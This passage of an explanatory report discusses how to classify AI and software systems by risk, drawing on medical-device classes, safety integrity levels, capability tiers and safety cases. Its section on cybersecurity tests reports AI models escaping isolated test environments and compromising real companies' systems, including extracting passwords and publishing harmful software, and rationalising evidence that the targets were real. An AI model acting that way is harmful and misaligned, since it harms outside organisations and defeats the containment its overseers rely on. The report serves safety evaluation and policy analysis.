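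Where possible, the developer would express the risk in numbers. In the memo's illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly minor harm might be acceptable but a 95% chance might not, and for a serious harm a 1% chance might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. Cybersecurity suits this method because companies already report many attacks, and AI will probably cause minor incidents before major ones. For risks that nobody can quantify, the developer would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial signs of it as lower ones. Caputo and colleagues would use capability alone only where neither numbers nor scenarios work.

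They rank capability last for three reasons. A model's abilities can be *jagged*, weak at most tasks in a field but excellent at a few, so an average score may hide the dangerous abilities. A test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. A score also does not measure how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

Because measurements are uncertain, the memo recommends a safety buffer that moves borderline systems into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement error is larger and where the harm would be worse. For example, METR calculated from an unredacted Anthropic report that AI progress was running at 1.97 times the baseline rate, just under the company's research threshold of 2, according to Zinner. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July 2026, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations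 leaned towards thinking it had not. With even a 5% buffer, 1.97 would have counted as meeting the threshold.

The memo also proposes that developers assign tiers repeatedly, from before training until after release. An unchanged model can move to a higher tier if someone discovers a new jailbreak or a capable criminal group appears. To save effort, developers might group older models with similar training and retest one from each group, though the memo acknowledges that nobody knows how well this would work.

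This is a more complete account of risk than a capability threshold, but it needs estimates that developers often do not have. The memo describes how to build the tiers but does not test them on a real model. Its order of preference also leaves capability as the fallback for the least understood risks, including some that frontier developers worry about most.

### Training compute as an early stand-in

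Some precautions, such as protection against theft, must be in place when training starts, before there is a model to test. Caputo and colleagues would therefore assign a preliminary tier using forecasts based on the planned computing power, data and architecture.

A developer can estimate the computing power, or *compute*, with a common rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives

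6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This hypothetical model would be just above that threshold, so its provider would have to evaluate it for systemic risks. The provider can argue that its model does not present such risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as presenting them. Compute therefore sets a class that other evidence can overturn. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer cannot lower it by testing carelessly.

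Training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of ordinary progress. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. Developers could soon reach it with far less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the 10²⁶ in California's law on frontier AI.

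Lowering the compute threshold would catch those models along with many harmless ones. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that compute also predicts capability less well for models that specialise in a field such as biology, and for models that improve by reasoning longer before they answer. Compute is most useful for deciding which models to test first.

### One model with two levels of danger

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). If someone asked Fable 5 about certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes in response to harmless requests. It warned that without the safeguards, people could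 misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Fable and Mythos belong in the same capability class, but they may belong in different classes if the criterion is deployment harm, because most users cannot easily reach Fable's dangerous abilities. The main objection to capability classes is that they measure what a model could do rather than what it will do when used by the people who have access to it.

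Developers largely accept this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how its developers test them. In the developers' view, a capability class identifies the safeguards a model needs, and a separate assessment, such as the one in Anthropic's risk reports, then estimates the risk that remains.

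It also makes sense to assign the class before counting the safeguards, because a jailbreak or the theft of a model can quickly remove them while the underlying ability remains. Under the FDA's documentation levels, makers similarly assess the risk before they apply any controls. The argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. Caputo and colleagues conclude that, if attackers can remove the safeguards, some extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards their developers add.

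This reply works for deliberate misuse, where the danger comes from what the model can do. It works less well for accidents, which often happen because a model is bad at its task or has too much access. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI partly accounts for this, since it depends on how much people rely on a system and what the system can reach. But the frontier thresholds cover only catastrophes, so a model could be below all of them and still kill a patient by miscalculating an overnight insulin dose. The clinic that uses the model therefore needs a class for its own product, whatever class the developer gave the model. The clinic can leave weapons tests to the developer and use its own testing time to check dose calculations.

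## The case for one demanding standard or an argued safety case

Assigning a safety class to every product and a capability tier to every model takes time, and people can get the labels wrong. A company could avoid this by evaluating everything it releases to the same high standard. Or it could drop the fixed lists of tests and require whoever wants to release a system to argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough.

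### Building everything to class C

The Johner Institute advises building all medical software to class C, partly because teams sometimes spend more time debating a class than they would save by choosing a lower one. Suppose the extra design documents for class C take six working days. If a developer, a risk manager and a doctor each spend two days establishing that class B is enough, the company has saved no time.

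The Johner Institute also argues that developing to a lower class makes undetected errors more likely. The maker of class A software does not have to verify individual units, so a fault that the system tests miss could reach patients. Developers struggle to follow different rules for different parts of one product, which can cause trouble in an audit. The records for a lower class may not satisfy other rules. For example, EU medical device law requires a description of the software's design, which IEC 62304 does not require for class A.

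The institute considers IEC 62304 only a minimum. The institute sells courses and consulting on the standard, and it gives no figures for how many more errors remain in software developed under the lower classes.

The aircraft software standard, DO-178C, offers some indirect support for using one demanding standard. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), it sets 26 objectives for level D, 62 for level C, 69 for level B and 71 for level A, the highest. A maker that already works to level C would have only nine more objectives to meet at level A. But some objectives take far more work than others, so the count may understate the difference.

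### What one standard would cost for AI

The institute's argument depends on the top class adding little to what good developers already do. That is much less true of AI evaluation. The project described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took about four person-months for a single safety case. A company that released 30 AI products and major updates a year would need 120 person-months, or ten full-time reviewers, to review them all as thoroughly. Much of that effort would go to products like the email sorter. A company that could not afford that many reviewers would probably lower the standard for every product, including the overnight insulin system.

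A single standard prevents under-classification, which is placing a system in a lower risk class than its possible harm warrants. It also removes the incentive to argue for a lower class. A company could keep some of this benefit by applying one high standard to the work that takes little effort to repeat. Every system could get the same automated tests, careful elicitation and records of which version the testers used, while the company rationed expert time, realistic trials and outside review. The draft second edition of IEC 62304 is a similar compromise, with two levels instead of three.

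### Safety integrity levels and what they assume

Many industries outside medicine use *safety integrity levels* (SILs) in place of software safety classes. For example, a factory robot may have a light barrier that stops it when someone steps through the beam. Engineers analyse the hazard, decide how much risk is tolerable, and give the stopping function a level from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. Each level has a target for how often the function may fail when someone needs it, which for SIL 4 is between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

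Engineers can check hardware against such a target by measuring how often parts fail. For software, they apply stricter development techniques at higher levels, assuming that these make failures less likely. They also assume that they can identify the hazards in advance and that how they design and build the software determines what it does.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, finds two limits in applying this method to AI. One concerns tolerable risk. A machine-learning model can fail in new and unpredictable ways that engineers cannot quantify as they do the failures of industrial control systems. The clinic, for example, would expect its model to rank some messages about chest pain wrongly, but it might not expect the model to rank a message lower because the patient apologised for bothering the nurse.

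The other limit, Khlaaf argues, is that many techniques for checking ordinary software do not transfer to machine-learning models. Engineers can check ordinary software through static analysis, which examines code without running it, or formal verification, which proves that code meets its specification. Khlaaf writes that researchers had not yet developed equivalents for machine learning or were still working on them. Even with better techniques, she writes, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Two developers could follow the same design rules, train on different patient records and end up with models that make different mistakes.

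Khlaaf would still apply the strict techniques to the ordinary code around a model. She cites a coding error in which an undefined number caused an autonomous vehicle to accelerate uncontrollably. She would extend the checks on the model itself to the training data and where it came from.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) estimates that models for common classification tasks generally get between one input in ten and one in 1,000 wrong, which is 10 to 10,000 times the failure rate that SIL 4 allows. However, the standards apply these numerical targets only to random hardware faults, so developers of conventional software never have to show that their software meets them. A committee writing a list of AI techniques for each level would therefore have no stated measure of how effective those techniques must be.

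Railway engineers express the targets as hourly rates. At SIL 4, a function may fail dangerously about once in 11,000 to 114,000 years of operation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts these targets with the typical accuracy target of 80–99% for AI models. The comparison is rough, because accuracy is measured per decision rather than per hour, and a train could combine several detectors. Still, an obstacle detector that made one decision an hour with 99% accuracy would be wrong about once every four days.

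IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for safety integrity levels (SILs), recommends against using AI at SIL 2 or above, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). A company that followed this advice and held all its safety functions to the top level would have to build them without AI.

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is more optimistic about assigning the levels. Engineers who set a SIL treat the control system as a black box and ask what would happen if it behaved wrongly, so it doesn't matter whether the box contains AI. This argument is convincing for a product with a fixed job. Too much insulin, for example, is dangerous whatever kind of software chose the dose. But assigning a level does not tell engineers how to meet it, and a general-purpose model has no fixed job to analyse.

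### A defined operating domain

Khlaaf's remedy is to define the system's job first. She borrows the idea of an *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in a storm, so a good result in one setting does not justify using the car in another. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design for particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

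For AI, she describes the domain under five headings:

- the application
- the people involved
- the part of the system through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as race or age
- the assets at stake, such as data or money

Assessors work through combinations of these to list the hazards. They rate each hazard by severity and frequency, add safeguards and rate it again, repeating this until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin cancer classifier poorly represents some groups of patients, so the classifier may miss cancers on darker skin. She rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency. It would be easy to miss in a test that reported only average accuracy across all patients.

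Under this approach, a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use. Even five options under each of the five headings would give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Khlaaf also does not settle how to estimate how often AI systems fail, so her remedy only partly overcomes the first limit she identified.

Defining a domain is also of little use if nothing keeps the system inside it. If the clinic tests its ranking model only on messages that adults write in English, it needs a way to send other messages straight to a nurse. Otherwise, its test results will not apply to many of the messages the model receives.

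### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A developer that writes a safety case chooses tests to suit its own system and explains why they are enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as car making and healthcare. Adler and Klaes recommend it for AI in place of fixed lists for each safety integrity level (SIL). Under their approach, the developer would first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job and that the rest of the system limits the damage when the model is wrong, and only then argue that the model's own failure rate is low enough.

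A safety case contains *claims*, which are statements about the system or its surroundings, and *evidence*, which is the data that supports them. An *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that if criminals used its model for a new type of cyberattack, it would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer breaks this claim down into detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five days, and shutting off the model within one more day. The argument also needs a claim that no time is lost between these steps. As evidence that it can shut off the model in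 a day, the developer offers a successful test of its emergency procedure.

A reviewer might accept the test result but object that the test was unrealistic, because the company would not follow the procedure when a shutdown would cost it money. Another defeater is that cyberattacks sometimes go unnoticed for long periods, so detection within a day looks doubtful. The developer has to show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or record it as a small remaining risk that someone has decided to accept. Until then, the seven-day claim and every claim that relies on it count as unsupported.

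A developer can use defeaters to direct testing to where it would change the conclusion. Running the same planned drill 20 more times would not answer the objection about commercial pressure, but an unannounced drill on a busy day might. Barrett and colleagues suggest choosing which doubts to investigate first by how likely each is to be correct, how much it would weaken the case and how much work it would take to settle.

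A test can also be too weak to support a claim, however often the developer runs it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe a measure of how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a safe model would pass a test 95% of the time and a dangerous model would pass it 90% of the time. A pass then scores 0.05 / 1.85, or about 0.03, so it is almost no evidence of safety. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, the score is 0.9. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would use rough ratings such as "low" and "high" instead of exact figures, but the calculation shows why a developer should ask how a dangerous model would perform before paying for a larger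 test.

### How much confidence is enough

A developer can always look for more defeaters, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Barrett and colleagues base this decision on how critical the system is. The more critical it is, the more confidence decision-makers need in the main claim, and the more work it takes to provide it. For a less critical system, the developer can accept more doubt and stop earlier, and a numerical estimate of confidence might help it choose when. For the most critical systems, Barrett and colleagues expect that maximum effort may be necessary anyway.

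The required effort also depends on what the developer claims. A claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all would be very hard to support. A developer could argue with more confidence that the model has less than a stated chance of contributing to $1 billion of damage. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "95% confidence" unless they know what the claim is.

For cars and aircraft, standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers must decide for themselves how much rigour is enough. A year later, Feakins and colleagues found that frontier developers lacked the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

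Calculating confidence does not solve the problem. In the seven-day example, the main claim depends on seven judgements: how strongly each of three pieces of evidence supports its claim, whether an assumption behind each piece holds, and whether the company would avoid delays between steps. If these are independent and each has a 95% chance of being right, confidence in the main claim is only

0.95⁷ ≈ 70%.

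To reach 95% confidence overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven steps, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could achieve this for judgements about the future, and the example is only a fragment of a full safety case. A more thorough argument can also score lower, because every additional step that carries any doubt reduces the total. Separate lines of argument for the same claim might raise the total.

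Few practitioners trust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Some of those interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also asked whether an analyst can trust the confidence estimate itself and how to know when to stop looking for defeaters.

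Without agreed criteria, two competent auditors could read the same safety case and reach different decisions, a problem Adler and Klaes acknowledge. They add that a checklist can be faster and cheaper because it takes less reasoning, and that people with a strong background in both safety and data science are extremely rare. A small company may therefore be able to complete a list of required tests but not write a good safety case.

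A developer can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers risk this when they rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights did not crash. A safety case should likewise cover how the developer trained the model and how it will monitor the model after release.

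AI tools make it easier to produce a convincing document that nobody has thought through. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that the existence of a safety case may no longer prove that anyone understands the system. They propose that the person approving a release should have to explain the case, predict how the system would behave and say what would change the decision. They designed tests for this using a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this quickly.

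### Using a rating inside a safety case

Even with a safety case, someone still has to judge how serious a failure would be. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour more rigorous arguments, say that not every system needs the highest level of assurance. They would adapt a safety case to a lower safety integrity level (SIL) by making weaker claims or requiring less or lower-quality evidence. For example, a developer might replace automated code analysis with human inspection, and would then have to show that the inspectors catch errors instead of showing that the analysis tool works. The developer should not just delete an awkward claim, since that would leave a gap in the argument.

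Feakins and colleagues also treat SILs as one tool within the risk assessment behind a safety case. They suggest that the capability levels AI companies have set could be a counterpart, although SILs tend to be based on industry standards and the AI levels on voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how confident auditors are in their conclusions. The level needed would depend partly on the cost of the audit and the consequences of a mistake, so somebody would still have to estimate the possible harm.

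A company could therefore use a safety class to decide how strong the argument must be and a safety case to decide which tests would make it strong enough. For the clinic's appointment reminders, the case might fit on one page, with phone records showing that staff reach absent patients in time. For the insulin system, outside reviewers would search for defeaters, and the clinic would have to answer each one. For example, a reviewer might ask whether any of the simulated patients had gone to bed without dinner, which a rule based on class alone might not require testing even if it required thousands of simulated nights.

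## Whether the worst harm can be bounded before release

A software's safety class and the strength of argument its safety case needs both depend on an estimate of the worst harm a failure could cause. An infusion pump's maker can usually produce that estimate before release, but a chatbot's developer often can't.

*Bounding* severity means showing, before release, that the harm cannot exceed a certain level. A maker needs a bound to argue that software's possible harm is not severe enough for class C. A maker also needs one to be confident that class C is strict enough, because its requirements make sense for software that might kill a few people before someone stops it, but perhaps not for software that might kill thousands.

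### What limits the harm from an infusion pump

The pump's intended use narrows what the maker has to consider. If the pump delivers fluids and medicines at up to 999.9 mL per hour, the maker can list the drugs that hospitals give this way and work out what too much or too little of each would do.

The maker also knows roughly who the patients are. A dosing error that an adult would easily recover from could kill a newborn, so the worst case depends on whether newborns are among the intended patients. If hospitals would predictably use the pump for newborns anyway, the maker has to count that as foreseeable misuse.

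Each pump serves one patient at a time. All 50,000 pumps of one model may contain the same fault, but it will usually hurt patients one by one, as the conditions that trigger it arise on different wards. Hospitals can report the first injuries, and the maker can then warn other users or recall the pumps.

Physical limits also help bound the harm, since a pump cannot deliver more medicine than the bag holds. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) points out that even a rocket, which can fail far more violently, has effects that stay within well-understood limits. The paper contrasts this with advanced AI, which could fail in new ways that change its surroundings and lead to "potentially unbounded harms".

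### Why these limits often fail for AI

Many AI systems accept almost any input. A pump that takes a four-digit rate has at most 10,000 possible rates, and a tester could try every one. A patient who writes ten words to a chatbot, choosing each from 1,000 common words, can produce 10³⁰ different sequences. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the rest. Open-ended input also makes it harder to limit what a system is used for and who uses it. A patient can ask an appointment assistant about chest pain, and a child can type into a chatbot meant for adults.

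The limit of one patient at a time is weaker when many people use the same system. Suppose two million people a day use a health chatbot and one in 50,000 gets dangerous advice. That is 40 people a day, or 280 if the developer takes a week to notice. Unlike the pump maker, the developer can switch off the chatbot everywhere at once if it runs on the developer's own servers. The total harm therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the problem.

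Separate products can also share a fault if they use the same or similar models. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, several healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same diagnostic bias, and one group of patients is worse off at all of them. Doctors then adapt their practice to the models, which makes the bias harder to correct.

A system's power to act matters most when nobody can list what it could affect. The clinic's overnight insulin system acts without approval, but it can change only one drug, and only for enrolled patients. An AI agent with internet access and a company's passwords could alter records or run programs on computers its developer doesn't know about.

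IEC 62304 classifies software by the harm that could result if it fails, but AI can also do harm by succeeding. Wisakanto and colleagues separate *incompetence-based hazards*, where a system fails at something people want, from *competence-based hazards*, where it succeeds at something people don't want, such as inventing an effective new scam for a thief. The researchers expect competence-based hazards to cause the larger harms and to be harder to predict, since tests usually target known kinds of failure. The worst harm of this kind grows with the model's abilities, which the developer may not fully know before testing.

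### The FDA's difficulty with generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in November 2024, to discuss medical devices that use *generative AI*, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. The agency's device classes, I to III, apply to the whole product and are separate from the software safety classes. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the FDA's discussion paper for the meeting, does not set policy, but it acknowledges that the agency may struggle to classify a device by risk "if the device's intended use is not well-defined".

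The worst harm is hard to bound before release partly because a generative model can invent things. A hospital might use one to summarise conversations between doctors and patients, which sounds like office work. If the model adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the product is in effect diagnosing patients, which changes the worst harm it could cause even though the maker's description of it stays the same.

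The FDA's other main example is an app that lets people check whether a herb and a drug interact. An ordinary version looks up published reports, and the FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against such apps because it considers them low risk. A generative version might invent an interaction or advise the patient to take a different combination. Such advice would go beyond the app's intended use because it directs treatment.

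Device makers also often build on another company's model, and may be unable to find out how it was trained or control later changes to it, which could alter what the device does. When the paper came out, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that continues to learn.

Two devices with the same intended use can carry different risks. In the United States, a maker can often bring a low- or moderate-risk device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA thinks a generative AI device would probably raise different safety questions from an older device with the same purpose, in which case the maker could not rely on the comparison.

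The FDA still expects to be able to classify these devices if it understands the product's design, the underlying model and the controls on it. It also wants makers to demonstrate the limits of the intended use, and it suggests that generative AI may be the wrong tool for some purposes. The maker of the herb app could avoid much of the problem by keeping the version that only looks things up.

### A depression chatbot that loses its prescriber

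At its next meeting, in November 2025, the committee considered what happens as a product's use widens. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the discussion paper for that meeting, describes a hypothetical chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist. The patient in the example has major depressive disorder and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The maker then considers widening the product's use in stages.

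| Version | Intended users | Clinician's role |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Adults of 22 or over with diagnosed depression who are not in therapy | Diagnoses the patient and prescribes the chatbot |
| Over the counter | People with diagnosed depression | Has made the diagnosis but does not prescribe |
| Autonomous | People with symptoms of depression but no diagnosis | None |
| Several conditions | People who feel sad and may have no diagnosis | None |

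Depression can lead to suicide, so the worst harm to any one user is death in all four versions. In the prescription version, however, the clinician acts as an external risk control and can keep the chatbot away from patients who are too ill for it. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members wanted a full evaluation before anyone prescribed the chatbot, including a check for causes such as substance use or a metabolic condition. They also wanted the patient and clinician to have a plan in case symptoms got worse. With good evidence that these checks work, the maker might argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

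That argument gets weaker at each stage. When the chatbot is sold over the counter, nobody checks whether the patient has become more ill since the diagnosis. The autonomous version might treat someone for depression while a metabolic condition goes untreated. The last version is intended for people who feel sad, and the maker can no longer say much about what illnesses they have or how severe these might be. The likely harm rises along with the number of users, because the chatbot now reaches people whom a clinician would have sent elsewhere.

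The committee was more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than with treating moderate or severe depression. The risks it listed for the wider versions included self-harm and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot that seems human. It suggested that trials may need to show that the autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement. It wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. It also called for large, well-controlled trials in children and adolescents, and a product designed for each age group.

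Under these answers, evaluation gets deeper as the clinician's role shrinks, but the software safety class might not rise. If the prescription version is already class C, the class stays the same even though the chatbot loses its main safeguard and gains many more users. The committee did not assign the versions to risk classes or say how large the trials should be.

The meeting was also about products that are rarely regulated as medical devices. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Most mental health apps on sale were consumer wellness products that the agency had not reviewed.

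### Companion chatbots sold as entertainment

A chatbot with no medical purpose can still do serious harm. Character.AI offered entertainment and companionship through conversations with invented characters. It later faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The lawsuits do not establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, but a developer that rated severity only by a product's purpose could miss the risk of such harm.

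If the developer of such a product considered only its stated use, the worst harm might be a dull or offensive story, which suggests class A. But a lonely teenager might confide in a character about suicide, and the character's replies could matter a great deal. A developer that followed the medical rule on foreseeable misuse would have to include that conversation in its worst case. The software would then be class C unless a safeguard outside it reliably protected the user.

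The medical approach also partly addresses the problem of developers who rely on a disclaimer. The FDA explains that, under American law, a product's design and distribution can be evidence of its intended use, alongside its maker's statements. An AI companion that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them every evening looks more like emotional support than a game does, regardless of its terms of service.

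Applied strictly, this reasoning might put almost every open-ended chatbot in class C, since a distressed person could use any of them. A developer could reasonably distinguish between products by how often conversations with distressed people happen and how much users rely on the answers. But it would need data on real use, and it may have little before release.

### Severity beyond a single death

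IEC 62304 has no class above C, so software that could kill one person must meet the same requirements as software that could kill many thousands. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a scale of six harm severity levels that extends beyond the medical classes.

| Level | Name | Deaths | One of the reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | A bad multi-car crash |
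| 2 | Tragic | 20 or more | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 or more | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 or more | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million or more | The Second World War |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Starting from 21 and multiplying by 34, 55, 89 and 144 in turn gives

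21 → 714 → 39,270 → 3,495,030 → 503,284,320,

which Wisakanto and colleagues round to the figures in the table. Each step is larger than the last, to reflect how harm can spread through connected systems. They chose the starting point to give practical categories, so the exact boundaries have no deeper justification. Unlike the IEC rule, the scale also covers harm such as financial loss, unemployment and environmental damage.

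The scale would separate products that class C groups together. If a clinic has 15 patients on its overnight insulin system, even a fault that killed all of them would stay in level 1. If a manufacturer sends the same update to 100,000 patients in one night, a fault in it could in principle reach level 4. The manufacturer could reduce the worst case by updating a few patients at a time.

For a general-purpose model, nobody can set a similar ceiling by counting patients, because someone can always imagine a route to level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace particular routes from a model's abilities to a harm and give each route a severity level and a likelihood level, rather than rate the model by its worst imaginable outcome. Most neighbouring likelihood levels differ by a factor of ten, because nobody knows enough to justify more exact figures. Rating routes makes the scale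 usable for general-purpose models, but it brings back the probability estimates that a severity rule was meant to avoid. For events that have never happened, those estimates may be wrong by far more than one level.

Other scales set their boundaries elsewhere. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, the highest of five levels starts at more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. For OpenAI, harm is "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The British scale consulted for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses "severe" for 101 to 1,000 deaths. According to the same review, New York's RAISE Act defines catastrophic harm as more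 than 50 people killed or severely injured, or over $1 billion of property damage. An event that kills 200 people is catastrophic under the New York law, severe on the British scale and below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, so a developer that adopts one of these terms also needs to adopt its threshold.

People also disagree about how severe an incident was after it has happened. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research on a public database of AI incidents whose curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information. It recommends ranking harms rather than giving them precise scores. Given this disagreement about known incidents, developers should not expect to forecast severity very precisely before release.

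### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

The harm from a test in a simulated network seems to have a clear upper limit. The companies in it are fictional, their data is invented, and the test computers have no connection to the internet. Under the medical rule, that isolation would count as an external risk control and could justify a low safety class.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.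 Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

In the most serious case, a model extracted passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another model published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

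Anthropic found the incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. If reviewers had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Random spot checks are therefore a poor way to find out whether a safeguard is missing.

The low rating of these tests depended on a safeguard that was missing. IEC 62304 requires a manufacturer to show that an external control is in place and works, and a proper check of the connection would probably have revealed the error. As Anthropic acknowledges, a test with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", but an advanced agent can be a substantial threat even without access to sensitive information.

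OpenAI's case is harder to fit into the medical approach because isolation was in place and the models found a way through it. A pump's software cannot look for a way around its flow limiter, so the maker can test the limiter separately and rely on the result. A model that is good at breaking into computers may also be good at escaping isolation, and the better it is, the less its developer can rely on earlier tests of the safeguard with weaker models.

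Anthropic's explanation also changed as it investigated. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, adds that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In September Anthropic reported that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

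None of these organisations reported injuries, so the incidents would not count as harm under the IEC classification rule. They still matter for evaluation depth because some changes that make a test deeper also make it more dangerous. Testers had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards to see their full abilities. In a separate test in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A developer that runs more realistic tests because it doesn't know how severe the harm could be has to include the harm those tests could cause in its estimate.

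### What a developer can do when severity stays unbounded

A developer that cannot bound the harm can put the system in the top class, narrow its permitted use, add external controls, release it gradually or withhold it. Which of these helps most depends on why the harm cannot be bounded.

**Putting the system in the top class** follows the IEC rule for unclassified software and resembles the precautionary capability tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI have used. It protects against underestimating severity, but expert testers may spend months on a system that turns out to be harmless. It also assumes that deeper testing would find the dangerous behaviour. The FDA doubts that testing before release can do this alone, because nobody can reasonably try every input and some behaviour may be unexpected. The developer therefore gets more evidence about the system but still can't set an upper limit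 on the harm it could cause.

**Narrowing the permitted use** can restore a limit on the worst harm. The maker of the depression chatbot could restrict it to adults with mild symptoms and require a code from their clinician before it starts. The clinic's reminder system could let the model choose from 20 approved replies instead of writing its own, so that a doctor could check every reply in an afternoon. Such restrictions also reduce the work of testing. The FDA notes that controls on inputs and outputs, or a model specialised in one topic, may allow evaluators to use established numerical tests. However, the product becomes less useful, and people with unusual questions may get no answer.

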